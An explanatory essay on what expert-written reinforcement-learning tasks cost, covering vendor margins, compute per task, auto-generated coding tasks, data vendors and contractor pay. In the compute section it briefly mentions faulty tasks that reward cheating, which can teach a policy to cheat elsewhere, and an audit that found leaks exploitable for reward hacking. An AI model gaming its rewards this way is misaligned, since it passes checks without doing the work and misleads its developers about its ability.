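Mercor's *Legal Expert*, a job advertisement for employment lawyers, offers $100 to $150 an hour for designing workplace scenarios, writing reference answers and grading models' work. Suppose a task like the Harrow covenant memo takes one expert eight hours to write, a second expert two hours to solve blind, and reviewers another two hours. At $125 an hour, the midpoint of the range, those twelve hours would cost $1,500.

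The vendor then adds its margin. If it keeps 40% of the sale price, it has to charge

1,500 / (1 − 0.4) = $2,500

That is above the usual range of $200 to $2,000 per task that people in the industry gave Barber and Denain in early 2026, though a few very complex software tasks cost $20,000. On a $200 task, a vendor with the same margin has $120 left for labour, which buys less than an hour of the lawyer's time. The vendor therefore can't pay one lawyer to draft the task carefully and a second to solve it blind, unless it sells the task more than once.

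Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive use costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale. If five laboratories each pay $500 for a task, the vendor receives $2,500, and a laboratory that wants it alone would pay $2,000 to $2,500. The extra money only keeps the task from competitors, which makes more sense for a rare kind of work than for a routine spreadsheet exercise that another vendor could easily write.

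Tasks that involve software also need a working copy of it. Barber and Denain cite costs of about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website and about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If each copy supports 200 tasks, the website adds $100 to the cost of a task and the Slack copy adds $1,500, which is as much as the expert's work costs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, and that laboratories pay for each one once and keep it for future models. Two hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $4 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

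Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the country's data trade, gives a price of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of real user behaviour (about $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar). A record of a complex job, with every step across several programs, can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). However, a high price doesn't prove that people produced the data. Huxiu cites the researcher Jinyan Su, who says many small start-ups sell almost entirely machine-made data, which costs them next to nothing to produce.

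### What an hour of human work buys

On the same assumptions, an hour of work produces 360 cuboids, 12 comparisons of chatbot answers or 450 filmed movements. An hour spent on an expert task produces a twelfth of a task, which sounds like very little. But a comparison judges one pair of answers, while a rubric can grade every attempt the policy makes. With 20 criteria and 64 rollouts, the grader makes

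20 × 64 = 1,280 checks

without further human work. This comes to about 107 checks for each of the twelve hours, at $1.17 in wages per check. If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the cost falls to 23 cents.

The 1,280 checks overlap, so they provide less evidence than 1,280 independent checks would. A memo with the wrong ratio will often have the wrong conclusion too, so checking the conclusion adds little to checking the ratio. All the attempts come from the same policy and tend to repeat its mistakes. If the expert wrote a criterion badly, all 64 checks of that criterion have the same fault.

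Shared errors can make a large number of checks much less informative than it seems. If the errors on any two checks have a correlation of ρ, the average of n checks is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 1,280 checks are worth about ten. In practice, errors on one criterion probably overlap more than errors on different criteria, so the real figure will vary from task to task. It still helps to explain why a second expert's two hours can be worth more than another thousand automatic checks.

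Comparisons can also be used more widely, because a reward model trained on them can score any number of new answers, including answers to tasks the raters never saw. The model has to predict what the raters would have preferred, while a rubric records what the expert wanted but only for one task. Comparisons are probably still better value if users want many small things, such as a pleasant tone in casual conversation.

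EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a result published by Mercor, which used 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, or roughly $34,000 to $345,000 for each percentage point gained. That range is too wide to show whether the tasks were good value, and Mercor didn't compare them with cheaper ones.

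### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025) that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. All three work at Mechanize, which builds such tasks for software engineering and sells them to laboratories, so they would benefit from a high price. Their argument is still worth considering because its assumptions are clear and readers can substitute their own.

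They calculate the computing cost of a task as

C = T × P × G × U

where T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in an attempt, P is the price per token, G is the number of attempts in a group, and U is the number of training runs that use the task. With 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 costs $480, and five runs cost $2,400.

The $15 was the price that customers then paid for text from xAI's Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues use it because a laboratory cannot sell processor capacity that it uses for training. The group of 64 comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1. In the experience of Erdil and colleagues, an attempt at an advanced task took about 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI had found that attempts were growing about fivefold a year, which gives 500,000 tokens a year later. At 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives $480 over five runs, so they put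 the sensible minimum price of a task in 2025 at around $500.

Some argue that data and computing are complementary, so a laboratory that spends heavily on one and very little on the other wastes most of its money. They compare buying a $100 task that needs $2,400 of computing to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

This is persuasive as a warning against bad tasks, but it doesn't follow that a good task has to be expensive. A laboratory should care about the total cost of each sound task,

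(C + p) / q

where p is the purchase price and q is the share of tasks that are sound. Suppose 95% of $1,500 tasks are sound. With $2,400 of computing, each sound one costs 3,900 / 0.95, or about $4,105. A $100 task is the better buy if more than 61% of such tasks are sound. If computing costs only $480, the cheap task wins even when just 28% are sound.

A faulty task may do more harm than the sum assumes, because a task that rewards cheating can teach the policy to cheat elsewhere. Faults can also be common. According to CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, two thirds of one set of environments released by the Chinese company Xiaomi had leaks in their logs of code changes. If only the remaining third were sound, and each task cost $100 plus $2,400 of computing, each sound task would cost $7,500. This is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because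 a leak doesn't ruin every attempt and CMLKevin and Sun are seeking support for a project to find such faults.

Falling token prices weaken the argument. With a price of $3 instead of $15, the lifetime cost would be $480. But laboratories train the newest models, whose prices usually fall more slowly than the price of a given level of ability. Attempts are also getting longer, and if their length grows fivefold while the price falls to a fifth, the cost per task stays the same. The customer price overstates a laboratory's cost because it includes the seller's profit, and a laboratory with spare processors may give up no sales by using them for training.

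Reuse supports the argument up to a point. Each extra run adds to a task's computing cost and spreads its purchase price, so a $1,500 task used in five runs costs $300 per run. But five runs is an assumption. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once the policy passes about 70% of attempts. If the next model starts above that level, the task is useful for only one generation, and its computing cost may be closer to $480 than $2,400.

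Automatic task generation is a bigger problem for Mechanize's case. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 code changes that programmers proposed on GitHub. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program then runs the project's tests before and after the change. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and nothing that worked has broken. This leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the changes. Another system, SWE-smith, plants bugs in working software and keeps those that break at least one test.

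The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At $1,500 per task, paying experts to write that many would have cost about $37 million. The GitHub tasks cost little, and a program could still check every one by running its tests. The same approach doesn't work for the covenant memo, because no existing test shows whether its advice is right.

So the argument fits law and finance better than ordinary coding tasks, although coding is Mechanize's own business. Erdil and colleagues could reply that GitHub supplies mostly small repairs. They expect future tasks to include running a simulated online shop or fixing a large system while customers use it, and nobody can extract those from a list of code changes. Passing the tests is also a low standard because, as one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass while some are much better engineered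 than others.

Their price forecast of "a few thousand dollars" looks too high so far. Prices in early 2026 ranged from $200 to $2,000, so only the highest reached the bottom of that forecast, and Huxiu's figure for complex Chinese data in November 2026 was about $1,400. Exclusive tasks in America may cost more. Spending on tasks is also still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development is around $19 billion in 2026.

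### The companies that sell data

Scale AI began with labels for driverless cars and later supplied ratings and sample answers for chatbots. Early in the AI boom, vendors like Scale hired people in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. The work later shifted towards professionals in the United States.

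Estimates of Scale's 2024 revenue differ widely. *Feeding the machine* gives a reported figure of $870 million, less than Surge's reported total of over $1 billion. Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion, which would keep Scale ahead of Surge. Both companies are private, and the estimates may also differ in what they count, such as whether they include money the vendor passes on to its workers.

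Scale lost much of this business in 2025, when Meta invested heavily in it and hired its chief executive. Several laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to know what data they needed most. A laboratory's orders can reveal its plans. For example, a sudden request for thousands of tax returns suggests what its next model is meant to do. This is partly why vendors hide their clients' names even from the people doing the work.

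Surge and Mercor gained from Scale's troubles. In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. Mercor's chief executive describes a network of more than five million experts and plans to sell to ordinary companies as well as laboratories in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications.

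Meanwhile, Sama, an older labelling company and former contractor to Meta and OpenAI, is closing and selling its assets, Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Sama blames lawsuits, so its closure is weak evidence that demand for labelling has collapsed.

Buyers are trying to keep prices down. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and wants enough suppliers to turn some kinds of environment into a commodity. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more in total, and it is building its own data team to avoid paying vendors' margins. By January 2026, more than 35 companies were selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. A single cancelled contract could put such a company out of business.

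Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. EconoTimes cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the figure, which covers all kinds of labelling, from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu puts China's whole core budget for advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $290 million. Both figures can be right if most of the $500 million pays for simpler work, but neither is reliable enough to support a precise total.

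Mercor expects the Chinese market to grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants more Chinese developers as clients.

### Pay for the people who make it

Pay varies widely. Mercor's employment lawyers earn $100 to $150 an hour, about seven to ten times the $15 an hour paid for home filming in Nigeria. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist at the top of the range who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

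High hourly rates don't guarantee a high income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. That averages about $133 each, roughly one hour's pay for a lawyer or four and a half hours' pay at $30. We can't tell from the average how many hours people worked. But the 30,000 are only about 0.6% of the five million people in Mercor's network, so most of the network presumably has no work from the company on a given day.

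Projects can also end without warning. Katya, a former journalist, had been counting on her first project for Mercor to cover the rent due in advance on a flat, but it lasted only days. 凤凰网 reports that her third project was almost identical to the first, except that she also had to write requests that the model would fail. She had no extra time for this and earned $8 an hour less.

Larger groups have had the same experience. AI Productivity's *Mercor's $10B Business* describes a project called Musen, with about 5,000 workers, that was replaced by one with lower pay. Futurism reports that Mercor dropped thousands of people and then offered them work at a lower rate. In its job advertisement, Mercor warns applicants that it may extend, shorten or end a project early depending on "needs and performance". This is fair notice that the work is insecure, but workers still don't know when their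 pay will stop.

By 2025, Scale and Surge both faced lawsuits in California over unpaid wages and misclassification, which means treating employees as independent contractors. Classification affects the price of data because employers generally owe employees a minimum wage and overtime, while contractors bear the risk of weeks without work.

Nearly all of the more than 30 workers in 凤凰网's report said that projects became more demanding over time while pay and deadlines got worse. Mercor requires many of them to run software that records what they do on their computers. A screenwriter called Chris (also a pseudonym) turned it off while reading instructions and after passing the time limit, working unpaid to seem faster. If enough people hide their extra hours, the vendor's managers will underestimate how long the task takes and set the next deadline even shorter.

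Mercor says it needs its monitoring software to record hours accurately and stop workers from cheating by using AI. Futurism reports that some Mercor workers did use AI to rate answers from AI. But pressure on workers can also cause this cheating. Mercor cut the paid time for one retail expert's tasks from eight hours each to five, then to three and a half, a total cut of 56%. She switched off the tracker and asked chatbots how to write a request that they couldn't answer. She then used another chatbot to make the result read more like human writing, so Mercor's client no longer got the human expertise it was paying for.

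Subcontracting can damage quality even more. Huxiu describes an order from a leading model developer in Beijing for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and coding, at 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept almost 40% and passed the work on for 30 yuan per item. A second company paid student agents and other middlemen 12 to 15 yuan per item. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, so at most 300,000 of the 5 million yuan the developer paid reached them.

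The developer could check only 3% to 5% of the items, so the contractors took great care over the first 5% and had a script fill in the other 95%. This works only if the contractors can predict which items the developer will check. A random sample of three would include a script-filled item more than 99.9% of the time, although the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

Chinese buyers have since become stricter. According to Huxiu, they now train a model with and without each supplier's data, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help. This test measures the data's usefulness to the buyer more directly than a worker's degree or the number of hours recorded. It can be unfair to suppliers, because the same batch may help one company's model but not another's.
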